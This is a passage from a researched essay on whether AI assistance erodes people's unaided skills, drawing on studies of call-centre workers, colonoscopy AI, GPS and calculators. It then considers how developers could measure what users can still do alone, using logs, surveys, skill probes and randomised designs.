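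The pattern over time also suggests learning. During outages one month after workers got the assistant, they were hardly faster than before they had it, but after three months they were clearly faster. The improvement was large among the third of workers who had followed the suggestions most closely in their first month, and absent among the third who had followed them least. If the improvement came from ordinary experience, both groups should have improved. But workers chose how closely to follow the suggestions, and those who followed them closely may have been keener to learn in general.

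For the outage result to be causal, chats during outages must also resemble other chats, and there is a sign that they didn't. The assistant shortened chats by only 10% to 15% while it was working, but chats during outages were even shorter. Losing the assistant is unlikely to have made people faster, so customers probably had easier problems during the outages, or something else was different. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that outages are "not necessarily random". Some workers who had logged in before a crash also kept their suggestions, so some chats in these periods may have been aided.

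The outage analysis also measures only speed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no record of whether individual chats solved the customer's problem, and chats also get shorter when workers give up sooner. There is reasonably good evidence that workers didn't slow down when the assistant failed, but weaker evidence that they had become better at the job.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided the outage results by how closely people had followed the assistant's suggestions, not by experience. The results therefore don't establish that inexperienced employees kept what they had learned, although this may be true and Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, takes the study to suggest it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did show that beginners gained most while the assistant was available. The least skilled fifth of workers solved 36% more problems per hour, while the most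 skilled fifth solved no more than before and did slightly worse on quality.

Weaker workers may also use more of the assistant's suggestions with customers. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, reports that the weakest fifth of workers followed 39% of the AI's suggestions and the strongest fifth followed 18%. But in the American company, workers of all skill levels followed suggestions about equally often.

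### Why doctors and support workers might differ

The other colonoscopy studies don't fit well with the idea that the two cases differ because experts have a skill to lose while novices have good examples to absorb. In Norway, the experts lost no measurable skill and the novices kept no measurable gain. In Japan, the doctors who improved were the ones already good at finding adenomas.

The kind of help probably matters more. A box around a suspected growth does part of the doctor's searching without showing how to search better, and it gives no feedback on growths that both the doctor and the AI miss. A suggested reply is a complete example of good work. The worker reads it, sends it, sees how the customer reacts and can write something similar next week. Tsipursky suggests that support workers learned because of this kind of feedback, but stresses that nobody has tested the idea. The Norwegian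 beginners provide some evidence for it, since they found more polyps with the boxes on and returned to roughly their old rates without them. The cover-letter experiments also fit, because people learned from seeing a finished letter.

The studies also measured different things. For support workers, a faster chat counted as an improvement. For doctors, the measure was thoroughness, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Someone who started to hurry would do better on the first measure and worse on the second. AI may therefore have changed people's behaviour in the same way in both places, though there is no direct evidence of this.

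If the kind of help does explain the difference, a terminal value has to depend on what the user could learn from the help, rather than being a fixed penalty for every task the assistant takes over.

### Ten years instead of three months

The longest exposure in this evidence is to software without AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Attributing this to the software assumes that the accountants once knew these tasks and would still have known them if they had kept doing them by hand. The second assumption is easy to accept, but the first is less certain after ten years because newer staff may never have learned the tasks.

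For software engineers, Lenharo's feature cites the trial by Shen and Tamkin, which didn't test whether people lost skills at work. For clinicians, it also cites a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but these figures don't measure ability.

Records that could show whether AI assistance erodes unaided skill are often missing. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that a study in American veterans' hospitals had no data on which colonoscopies used the AI, so the study could not track unaided skill. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to regularly schedule work or simulations with the AI off, and to audit performance with and without it separately. If hospitals also gave the AI to randomly chosen doctors first, they could distinguish a loss of skill from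 a change in patients.

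## Which lost skills matter

A fall in unaided performance is not by itself a harm. The accountants who forgot routine tasks after ten years of automated software had lost a skill, but they may not have missed it while the software was running. Few people today can use a slide rule, and hardly anyone minds. Withdrawal tests can't determine which losses matter, so a developer who wants to put a value on the state in which a conversation leaves the user has to decide that.

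Dependence is reliance that leaves a person worse off when the assistant is missing, wrong or changed. Nearly everyone depends on electricity in the same way, so identifying harmful dependence requires a further test. Several tests are plausible, but they give different results in real cases.

### Testing people without their tools

One argument implies that withdrawal tests measure the wrong thing. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to know in a notebook and looks it up where other people would remember it. They argued that the notebook is literally part of Otto's memory. *Enacting Media*, a paper on media and the mind, lists reliability, trustworthiness and accessibility among the conditions a device must meet to count as part of someone's mind. Otto would fail a memory test without his notebook,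 but that wouldn't show that the notebook had harmed him.

Clark extends this defence to current AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), writing that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". Research on distributed cognition goes further. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* explains that this research studies how people, tools and established practices share cognitive work, instead of starting from the individual. Both views make it natural to score the person and the assistant together, as CollabLLM's task-success term does.

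But a chatbot meets Otto's conditions less well than a notebook does, because its provider can quickly change it, whereas Otto's notes stay the same until he changes them. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and GPT-5.1 in March, and moved existing GPT-5.1 conversations to newer models. On 10 January 2026, it also accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasoned on the "Extended" setting, and it restored the old level on 4 February.

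A chatbot also contributes ideas of its own. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, place work with generative AI between creation that a person directs internally and thinking that extends into tools such as Otto's notebook. Otto decided what went into his notebook, but someone who accepts a suggested paragraph may end up making an argument they never had in mind.

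These replies limit Clark's defence without refuting it. A replacement model is often better than the old one, and anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can keep it unchanged. A loss of skill that is risky for someone who rents access to a model could therefore be harmless for someone who has their own copy.

### Whether the assistant will be there

If the assistant is always available, being unable to work without it may never matter. In *A Simple Model for AI-Induced De-skilling*, Chowdhury, Ding and Nwankwo (2025) analyse a person who has AI some of the time and must otherwise do the task alone. They find that the person should use AI whenever possible for some tasks and never for others, depending on how often the task comes up, how fast the person's skill deteriorates and how often they have access to AI.

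An invented example with the same three ingredients shows how such an all-or-nothing answer can arise. A task comes up $f$ times a year, at random moments. The AI scores $A$ on it. A person who has just done it by hand would score 1, but after $t$ years without practice they would score only $e^{-\delta t}$, where $\delta$ is the rate of forgetting. Doing the task once by hand restores the skill completely. If the person does a share $h$ of the tasks by hand, their average score is

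$$A(1-h) + h\cdot\frac{h}{h+\delta/f}$$

The fraction at the end is the person's average skill on the tasks they do by hand. It grows with $h$ because each of these tasks is practice for the next one. This makes the whole expression curve upward, so the best $h$ is always the smallest or largest possible value. The table uses $A = 0.95$ and $\delta = 1$, so skill falls to 0.92 after a month without practice and to 0.37 after a year.

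| Task comes up | AI unavailable | Never use AI | Use it half the time it is available | Always use it when available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 10% of the time | 0.981 | 0.959 | 0.939 |
| Monthly | 10% of the time | 0.923 | 0.905 | 0.910 |
| Monthly | 2% of the time | 0.923 | 0.904 | 0.935 |
| Yearly | 10% of the time | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.864 |

The second row is the problem case for conversation-level rewards. The AI scores 0.95 on each task and the practised person averages 0.923, so using the AI looks better every time. But the person does better overall by never using it, because the AI is unavailable for some tasks. If it is unavailable only 2% of the time, using it is better overall.

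But the average can hide poor performance on the rare tasks people have to do alone. In the third row, the person who always uses AI scores 0.19 on those tasks. That may be acceptable for expense reports but not for landing an aircraft. The availability test therefore needs to include how bad a failure would be as well as how often the assistant is unavailable.

Lost skills can still matter as AI becomes more reliable. Singh and colleagues point out that when AI fails less often, workers also get fewer chances to exercise their skill, so a firm has to involve them more to keep it at the same level. Users may also want to leave an assistant that still works, for example because the price has gone up, and lost skill can leave them little choice but to stay. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) treats lost skill as a switching cost that people face when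 they stop using AI and that grows the longer they have used it.

### Catching the assistant's mistakes

Even an assistant that is always available can be wrong, so one test of whether a lost skill matters is whether the user needs it to notice the assistant's mistakes. If an assistant makes mistakes on 5% of tasks and its user catches 80% of them, 1% of the results are wrong. If a better assistant makes mistakes on only 2% of tasks, but its user has become careless or unskilled and catches only 30% of them, 1.4% of the results are wrong.

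Varone and Crowston (2026) put this ability at the centre of their theory of AI and skill. They divide work with AI into framing the problem, prompting, interpreting the output and verifying it. Unless workers learn to verify, they argue, "learning by doing" turns into "doing without learning". Their paper is conceptual and offers propositions for others to test. Shen and Tamkin's experiment fits the theory, since the quiz gap was widest on finding bugs, the skill in the quiz closest to supervising AI-written code.

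But checking is often easier than doing. An editor can see that a chapter drags without being able to write a novel, and a programmer can find many faults by running the code on examples. A person much less skilled than the assistant may also change right answers to wrong ones. The test therefore doesn't justify protecting every skill that the assistant takes over.

How much it justifies depends on whether people can learn to check work they have never done themselves. If they can, they could give up writing code by hand and practise reviewing it instead. Otherwise, they need to keep doing a good deal of manual work to be able to supervise. Shen and Tamkin's experiment doesn't settle this because none of their groups practised only checking.

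### Skills that other skills need

A pupil who can't add fractions will struggle with algebra, even if nobody ever asks them to add a fraction again. Losing a skill that others build on therefore does more harm than a test of that skill would show. But the harm is easy to exaggerate. Giving up long division probably doesn't make anyone worse at judging an argument. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), reviewing what happens when people hand mental work to tools, cite research which concluded that cognitive training brings about limited change at best. That casts doubt on the popular idea that the mind, like a muscle, weakens all over without exercise.

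School calculators are the precedent with the most data. Studies found little harm to written arithmetic, though The Week's *'Deskilling'* repeats the common view that calculators weakened mental arithmetic while allowing more people to do mathematics. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies of calculators in schools. When pupils used calculators alongside traditional teaching, the average pupil's pencil-and-paper skills improved in every grade except the fourth (age nine or ten), where sustained use seemed to hold them back. Aimee Ellington's 2003 analysis of 54 studies found mixed results on tests without calculators, but no case in which calculators hindered the development of mathematical skills.

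The fourth-year exception may mean that pupils need to learn basic arithmetic before they use a calculator for it, or it may be chance, since it is one of many school years that Hembree and Dessart examined. The pupils were still learning to calculate by hand, so the studies don't show what would happen if schools stopped teaching it. An assistant can also decide what to calculate, which a calculator leaves to the pupil.

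There is less evidence on satellite navigation, and it is less encouraging. *Mindware*, an article on critical thinking in everyday life, cites research on habitual GPS use as an example of computers gaining efficiency at the expense of "the slower cultivation of organic brain power". In 2020 Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported on how well 50 regular drivers found their way through virtual environments. Those with more GPS experience had worse spatial memory when navigating by themselves. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more steeply.

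Heavy users' reason for taking up GPS was not that they felt they had a poor sense of direction, which makes it less likely that bad navigators just choose to use it more. But the drivers decided how much to use it, and 13 people is a very small sample. If the result is right, it matters mainly because people use spatial memory for more than driving, and forgetting the way to the airport would by itself be a small loss.

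The two precedents may differ because schools kept teaching arithmetic, whereas hardly anyone practises finding their way once a phone does it for them. This is a guess, since the studies measured different abilities in people of different ages.

### Skills people want for their own sake

Chess programs have played better than any human for decades, and people still train to play well. In *Should You Use AI for a Task?*, Schneier (2026) explains why some tasks are still worth doing yourself, using a comparison he borrows from another AI researcher. Someone whose job is to move heavy things across a room should use a forklift, but at the gym, lifting the weight is the point. Schneier, who teaches public policy, thinks students who have AI write their assignments are wasting their tuition.

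Availability and accuracy don't matter on this test. An assistant that was always available and never wrong could still deprive someone of writing poems they regard as their own. Cash and colleagues describe a study in which people who learned about a topic with AI felt less ownership of their knowledge than people who used Google search. They had also learned less, which may explain why they felt less ownership.

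Nobody values every skill, and two people may value the same one differently. A developer who rewarded an assistant for preserving users' baking skills would please someone who bakes bread for enjoyment and annoy someone who bakes it only because the shop is closed. Work and exercise also overlap more than the comparison suggests, since a junior lawyer who drafts a contract is serving a client and learning to draft at the same time.

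### When other people bear the loss

A person's reasonable decision to let a skill go may harm someone else. A patient, for example, has no say in whether their doctor stays able to find a growth that the software misses. *The AI Skill Trap* describes a less visible harm. Workers benefit from AI at once, but their use of it gradually lowers the quality of data, and no individual worker's payoff reflects that loss. The price of AI is then too low from society's point of view, and people use too much of it. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and it is a standard argument for intervening in choices that suit everyone who makes them.

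There is a good argument that people don't each have to keep their own skills. *The Age of De-Skilling* (Bownds, 2025) excerpts an essay by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who observes that human capability lies in networks of people as well as in individuals. No single person knows how to make a pencil from scratch, because that takes foresters, miners, chemists and others. When someone loses a skill, the network is unharmed as long as enough other people have it.

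That condition can fail if everyone relies on the same few assistants for the same skill. The failure would come from many conversations together, so no single user could prevent it. An assistant probably shouldn't try to prevent it either, because withholding help for the good of the profession would mean working against the user who asked. A hospital or licensing body seems better placed to make that decision.

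### What a person would endorse

The last candidate leaves the decision to the user. Reliance is healthy if the person would approve of it after thinking it over with the relevant facts, and harmful if they would not. This explains why the same help with a cover letter can be good for a job applicant who wants it done by noon and bad for one who wants to learn to write.

People's behavior is poor evidence of what they would endorse. The chess players with the button knew it was bad for their training, but pressed it more as the weeks went by. People may also not know how a tool affects their learning. The Turkish students who copied answers from GPT Base didn't think they had learned any less.

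A deeper problem is that people's answers can depend on when they are asked. Take the person in the third row of the table above, who always uses AI and scores 0.19 without it. Now, they might sensibly say they want to continue, because going back would mean a period of bad work. Before they started, they might have answered differently. The difficulty of going back makes the reliance look better to them the longer it lasts, so their approval can result from the dependence it is used to evaluate. Asking beforehand avoids this, but only if the person has a realistic forecast of what they will lose.

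OpenAI has committed itself to parts of this approach in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave. The April 2025 version calls the assistant "a tool designed to empower users and developers" and aims to "maximize users' autonomy" where that is safe and feasible. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section that discourages behaviour that could contribute to "isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant". Its examples concern emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness. Someone can forget how to write a contract without being lonely or attached to a chatbot, so avoiding emotional reliance would not by itself protect skills.

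OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also describes a commitment to optimise responses for user benefit and "not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". That rules out keeping people dependent in order to sell them more. It doesn't settle which response benefits someone who wants an answer today but would also like to be able to work it out next year. Respect for autonomy doesn't settle this either, because giving people what they ask for respects their present choice but may leave them with fewer choices later.

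### A student, a doctor and a programmer

The tests have different implications for different people. A student learning algebra will soon sit exams without the assistant and will need the methods for later courses. In Schneier's terms, the student is also at the gym, since the solved exercise has no value to anyone else. Nearly all of a session's value is in what the student can do afterwards, so the reward should give a large weight to unaided performance, preferably measured on new problems.

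When a doctor reads scans or does colonoscopies with AI, the result matters a great deal because mistakes harm patients, so it would be indefensible for an assistant to withhold a finding in order to teach. But the doctor still has to be able to notice what the AI misses and to work without it when it is off. That is why a fall in unaided detection like the one reported from Poland is worrying even if the AI is usually running. A suitable objective is to maximise aided performance while keeping unaided skill above some minimum.

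*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, explains why scoring each case separately doesn't achieve this. Each act of delegation may be reasonable, but together they can still erode the skill. The paper considers deskilling the easiest failure to repair in principle, because teachers can bring back the practice that AI displaced, and comparison with earlier assessments shows the decline. A student who never learned the skill has no earlier competence to compare with, so an assistant for students has to get the learning right the first time.

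The third user is an experienced programmer who will never write code by hand again. If one assistant is down, they can probably use another, and they may not want to keep the old skill for its own sake. They do need to describe the problem well and recognise when the code is wrong. The reward for this user should combine aided performance with the ability to find errors, and give no weight to writing code from memory. If people can only learn to find errors by writing code, this objective would have to be more like the student's.

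The difference can change which behaviour scores higher. Suppose the numbers from the earlier invented example apply to all three people. Answering scores 0.95 and leaves their skill, meaning their ability to do the task by hand, at 0.55. Coaching scores 0.80 and leaves it at 0.70.

| User | Invented objective | Answer | Coach | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Session score plus twice the skill | 2.05 | 2.20 | Coach |
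| Doctor | Session score, with skill of at least 0.60 | 0.95, but below the minimum | 0.80 | Coach, or answer and arrange practice elsewhere |
| Programmer | Session score only, if neither choice affects error-finding | 0.95 | 0.80 | Answer |

The doctor's row has two solutions because the minimum applies to the doctor's skill over time, not to each case. A hospital could let the AI help fully with every patient and keep the doctor in practice with simulations, whereas the student's practice happens in the session itself.

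A developer can't choose among these objectives from the request alone, because all three people might ask an assistant to explain the same statistical test. OpenAI acknowledges that an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation" or what the user will do with an answer. Some products let users switch on a coaching mode, and a question at the start of a conversation might be enough to distinguish the student from the programmer. For the doctor, the assistant would also need to know how much work they had recently done without AI, and how well they had done it.

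## What usage logs and surveys can show about unaided skill

A hospital can find out how well a doctor works without AI by switching the AI off for a day. An assistant's developer may have years of the same doctor's transcripts, but nearly all of them record work done with the AI's help.

Educational testers often model a person's chance of solving a problem alone as $\sigma(\theta - b)$, where $\theta$ is the person's skill, $b$ is the problem's difficulty and $\sigma$ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If an assistant makes every problem easier by an amount $h$, the chance becomes

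$$P(\text{solved with help}) = \sigma(\theta + h - b)$$

Aided work can reveal at most the sum $\theta + h$ of the user's skill and the model's help. If a user's skill falls by 0.5 in the month that a better model raises $h$ by 0.5, the results look the same as before. More transcripts wouldn't help, because each one reflects only the sum. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that a novice with AI can produce work indistinguishable from an expert's, because part of the competence is in the system.

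### Missing work and missing people

Transcripts also omit what people do elsewhere. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes an introductory programming course in which researchers recorded students' keystrokes. Students pasted in more text once the course allowed AI, but the researchers couldn't tell how much of it came from an AI. An AI developer can see the answer its assistant gave, but usually not whether the student pasted it, studied it or ignored it.

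Several people may use one account. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), a study of teachers in Sierra Leone, 40% of respondents said they had shared their phones so other teachers could use the chatbot.

People also choose which problems to bring to an assistant. Someone who asks only about things they can't do will look unskilled in the transcripts, and may still look unskilled as they improve, because they move on to harder questions.

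Comparisons between long-standing and new users can also be skewed by who leaves. In the March edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared users who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer ones. The longer-standing users' conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, or 3 to 4 points more after adjustments for the task and other differences. People may get better at using Claude with practice, but those with good results were also probably more likely to stay, and Anthropic had no data on people who had signed up a year earlier and since stopped. Claude also judged which conversations had succeeded. Since users had Claude's help in all of them, we can't tell from the higher success rate whether these people became better or worse at working alone.

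Good teaching could make this bias worse. If an assistant taught half its users to manage without it and they stopped using it, later transcripts would all come from people who still needed it.

People also ask for different things when the assistant changes. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, reanalysed a three-week experiment that randomly assigned 1,015 people to an AI that flattered them, one that contradicted them or a neutral one. They counted how often people asked the AI to make a judgment or decision for them on a personal question. The rate was 5.4% with the flattering AI, 5.5% with the contradicting one and 4.4% with the neutral one. A company that changed its model's manner for everyone at once could mistake such a difference for a change in the users themselves.

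### What a fall in questions could mean

Suppose a developer notices that someone's messages about spreadsheets have halved since the spring. The number of such messages in a month is

$$M = N \times p \times c \times m$$

where $N$ is how many spreadsheet tasks the person has, $p$ is the share for which they use any AI, $c$ is the share of those that they bring to this product, and $m$ is the number of messages per task. Any of the four could have halved. If $p$ fell, the person may have learned to do the work alone. A fall in $N$ could mean that they gave up on spreadsheets or changed jobs, and a fall in $c$ that they moved to a rival product. If $m$ fell, they may have stopped discussing the work and started handing it over whole.

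A drop in messages can mean that a user is delegating more. In the June edition of the Index (Anthropic, 2026), the median conversation that produced a blog post or article in Claude's chat and Cowork products had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, which works more independently, the median session that produced one had a single human prompt. Someone who switched from chat or Cowork to Claude Code for this work would send far fewer messages while delegating more.

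Totals across all users are also hard to interpret. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, but Anthropic attributes part of the fall to winter holidays, and a wave of new users brought more casual questions. Over the same period, the schooling needed to understand an average prompt fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years. But when users were compared at the same point in time, their prompts required almost one more year of schooling for each additional year since they had signed up. New users can therefore lower the average even if nobody's prompts get simpler.

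Other signals have similar problems. Harder questions may come from a user who no longer needs help with easy ones, or from one who has taken on work beyond their ability. A cleaner first draft may mean that the user has learned to write better, or that another AI wrote it.

### A logic-puzzle experiment with unaided tests

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* reports an experiment that randomised the price of help with logic puzzles and, unlike a usage log, measured how well people did without help. The analysis covers 124 American adults with university degrees. As in the study by Wu, Yao and colleagues, participants put six objects in order, working alone in the first and third phases and with help available for 20 minutes in the second. They had two attempts at each puzzle, were told after the first how many objects were in the right place, and saw the solution at the end.

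In the second phase, 42 people still had no help, 43 could buy help for 1.5 cents per request, and 39 could buy it for 2.7 cents. Each request revealed the position of one randomly chosen object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and the two prices were equal to 0.1 and 0.18 points.

Setting the price at random gave people a reason to use more or less help that was unrelated to their ability. People offered cheap help made 6.67 requests on average, compared with 3.33 for those offered expensive help, but individuals varied so much that the evidence for even this difference is weak (p < 0.10, one-sided). In the last phase, the three groups were about equally accurate, but people who had been offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those without AI and 87 for those offered expensive help. This difference in speed is the strongest of the randomised results, though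 it is one of several measures compared.

The researchers then predicted each person's unaided score in the third phase from their score in the second, as a developer with only usage records might. The score was the reward rate, the number of objects placed correctly per minute. For people who had used AI, the prediction was too high by 0.22 on average, about 6% of their third-phase average of 3.42. For people who hadn't used AI, it was too low by 0.15.

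A developer couldn't correct other people's aided scores by subtracting 0.22, because that figure depends on how many people in the sample used AI. The errors in an ordinary regression average out to zero, so the overestimate for the 49 people who used AI must balance the underestimate for the 75 who didn't. If everyone in the sample had used AI, the average error would have been zero, however much the AI had inflated their scores. The gap between the two groups is more informative. Among people with the same score in the second phase, those who had used AI did about 0.37 worse alone, on average, than those who hadn't. This comparison isn't randomised, because 33 of the 82 people who could buy help chose not to.

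### Separating starting skill from later change

To estimate how much each person had learned, the researchers treated skill as a hidden quantity that affects both accuracy and speed. For person $i$ in the first phase, accuracy $A$ and the logarithm of the time per puzzle $R$ are

$$A_{i1} = \mu_A + \theta_{i1} + \text{noise}, \qquad R_{i1} = \mu_R - \theta_{i1} + \text{noise}$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_R$ are the levels for a person of average starting skill. More skilled people are more accurate and take less time. The same equations apply in the third phase, with skill $\theta_{i3} = \theta_{i1} + \delta_i$. The change $\delta_i$ depends on where the person started and on how they worked in between:

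$$\delta_i = \alpha_0 + \alpha_\theta\,\theta_{i1} + \alpha_{\mathrm{solo}}\,\mathrm{Solo}_i + \text{noise}$$

$\mathrm{Solo}_i$ is the share of person $i$'s puzzle time in the second phase that they spent working before asking for help. It is 100% for someone who never asked. The model is Bayesian, which means the researchers began with loose assumptions about every unknown quantity and calculated which values the data made probable.

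For a person with average starting skill and an average share of time spent working alone, skill rose by 0.67 standard deviations of starting skill (95% interval 0.49 to 0.85). People who started lower gained more ($\alpha_\theta = -0.53$). Those who worked alone for longer also gained more ($\alpha_{\mathrm{solo}} = 0.125$), but the interval, 0.002 to 0.246, barely excludes zero. One extra minute of independent work out of 20 was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% less time per puzzle.

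The solo result is fragile. Everyone in the group without AI had a solo share of 100%, so the estimate partly reflects differences between the groups. Adding the price groups to the model lowered the estimate to 0.114, with an interval that included zero. People also chose when to ask the AI, so working alone for longer may be a sign of interest in the puzzles as much as a cause of learning.

The number of times people asked for help barely predicted their change in skill (a coefficient of 0.0004). This limits the use of chat logs, which contain the number of requests but not how long the person tried before opening the chat. But the model based on solo effort was only modestly better at predicting the scores of people left out of the fitting, so this experiment doesn't establish which behaviour a developer should track.

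The model doesn't use scores from the second phase. It can estimate skill because $h$ was zero in the first and third phases. Without those phases, even a more refined statistical analysis could not have separated the person's skill from the effect of the help.

### What developers have measured

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of "disempowerment" in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They had a language model rate whether a conversation could lead a user to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't authentically their own, or to actions that conflicted with their values. The most common severe problem, potential distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

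Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to a person, so their measure doesn't capture the person's skill. Under their definition, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered. To protect privacy, they also examined only single transcripts, so they couldn't follow anyone's ability over time.

They did include a four-level scale for reliance and dependency, with the top level for users who can't function without the AI. But the rating depends on what people reveal in one conversation. Some users write that they can't get through the day without Claude, while a programmer who has forgotten how to write a loop has no reason to mention it.

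Trends in the study's data are also hard to explain. Among conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues are uncertain about the cause. New Claude models came out around then, but the mix of people sending feedback may also have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more. In the same data, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation, so training on approval could make the problem worse.

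For the June report, Anthropic also linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to logs of up to 20 sessions per person. In the survey, 68% said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated most were about as likely to say so as everyone else. Anthropic acknowledges that the data "do not rule out skill erosion". The survey also left out people with fewer than five sessions, who might include some who had learned to do without Claude. In an earlier edition of the Index, from January, Anthropic asked whether AI might have a "net-deskilling" effect, but the question was about the content of jobs, not what individual workers can still do alone.

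OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial in which more than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Some had access to one of two versions of ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students through problems and checks their understanding. The others used ordinary online resources such as Google and YouTube. Students offered study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. There was no detectable difference in neuroscience, where technical problems had reduced study time. No group had ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the guided style was better than plain answers.

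OpenAI concluded that such trials miss how learning develops over time, and designed a set of measurements to follow the same learners for months. Some are automated ratings of transcripts, such as how long students persist with a difficult problem. Others are established tests of memory, creativity and critical thinking that students take inside ChatGPT before, during and after a period of access. Schools can add exam scores. In March 2026 OpenAI was trying out these measurements with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. The tests and exam scores matter most here because they could show whether high transcript ratings go with real ability. Until someone checks that, training a model on the ratings would risk producing conversations that only look educational.

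### Asking people about their skills

Surveys can cover work that never reaches the assistant, but they mostly measure what people believe about themselves. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 people who use it at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking on the task, while people more confident in their own ability reported more. The survey covered how much thinking people felt they did, but didn't test their skill. Somebody who thinks less about a routine email because the AI writes it well may be as capable of critical thought as before.

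Clinicians' worries depend heavily on whose skills they are asked about. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 70% of doctors were concerned that medical students and residents would lose skills, 40% were concerned about colleagues and 28% about themselves. Trainees may be more at risk, or people may find it easier to see the danger in others. Lenharo's higher figures on clinicians' fear of losing their skills come from the *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026) by Wolters Kluwer, which also sells software to clinicians. The survey question was "How concerned are you about deskilling?", which people could answer with the whole profession in mind.

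People don't reliably report even how they use AI. Cheng and colleagues asked 52 people how they used AI for personal questions and compared their answers with about 140,000 prompts they had donated. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent kind of request. Asking the AI to make a decision was the most common kind in the logs but ranked third in people's own accounts. Some of the mismatch may be because people understood the categories differently from how the software applied them to their prompts. In the logic-puzzle experiment, the session took only about an hour, but the researchers still excluded eight of the 150 people they had recruited because their accounts of using AI didn't match the log.

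*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) also found, in three experiments with 2,691 people, that participants used AI more than they had predicted and saved less time and effort than they had expected. The teachers in *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* instead reported more chatbot use than the logs showed, perhaps because some had used a colleague's phone. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), students' reported uses broadly matched the patterns in other researchers' logs. Self-reports can probably show which broad kinds of help are popular, but they are a poor substitute for testing what someone can do.

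### Ways to measure what users can do alone

A developer could occasionally invite users to take a short test without help. Even a few such tests would supply the observations at $h = 0$ that the logs lack. But a short test reveals little about any one person. For someone who can solve 70% of a given kind of problem, the score on three problems has a standard error of 26 percentage points, and on twelve it is still 13. Averages over many users are far more precise, but they represent all users only if the people who decline the test resemble those who take it. People may also cheat by using another assistant, as some did in Shen and Tamkin's pilots.

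Probes also reduce privacy because they create a record of what a person can't do, which an employer who pays for the account might want to see. Users would need to know who gets the results and be free to refuse the probes without losing access.

Latent-skill models from educational testing can help developers get more information from short probes. By estimating each problem's difficulty from many people's answers, a developer can compare users who did different problems and choose problems near each user's level. If some people do similar problems with and without help, the developer can also estimate $h$ and then learn something from the aided work between unaided tests. However, $h$ changes with every new AI model and may be larger for weaker users, so the unaided tests have to continue. The privacy problem also grows, because the developer could use the latent-skill model to assign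 ability scores to people who never agreed to a test.

In a random holdout, the developer withholds the assistant or one of its features from randomly chosen users for a time, so that both groups live through the same holidays and model updates. People without the assistant leave no transcripts, so the developer still needs a probe or an outside test to compare the groups. Some will switch to a rival, which turns the study into a comparison of two assistants. Outages act as unplanned holdouts, with the weaknesses described for the call centre. Taking away a tool that people pay for and use at work could harm them, so a planned holdout needs explicit consent. The people who rely on the assistant most are the least likely to give it.

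Randomised encouragement takes nothing away. A developer might suggest a coaching mode to half its users, chosen at random, and later test both halves. If the suggestion affects skill only by getting people to use the mode, the mode's effect on those it persuades is

$$\frac{\text{difference in average test score}}{\text{difference in the share who use the mode}}$$

If the suggestion raises use from 10% to 30% and the average score by 1 point, the effect is 5 points for the people who took it up. The price of help in the logic-puzzle experiment worked in a similar way. People offered cheap help made 3.34 more requests than those offered expensive help, and their reward rate rose by 1.32 between the first and last phases, compared with 1.66 for the other group. Dividing the difference in improvement by the difference in requests suggests a loss of about 0.1 correct objects per minute for each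 extra request. Both differences are too uncertain for this figure to be reliable, but a developer with millions of users could estimate them much better. Apart from the later test, this method intrudes little on privacy, though people may still object if they aren't told they are part of an experiment on how they learn.

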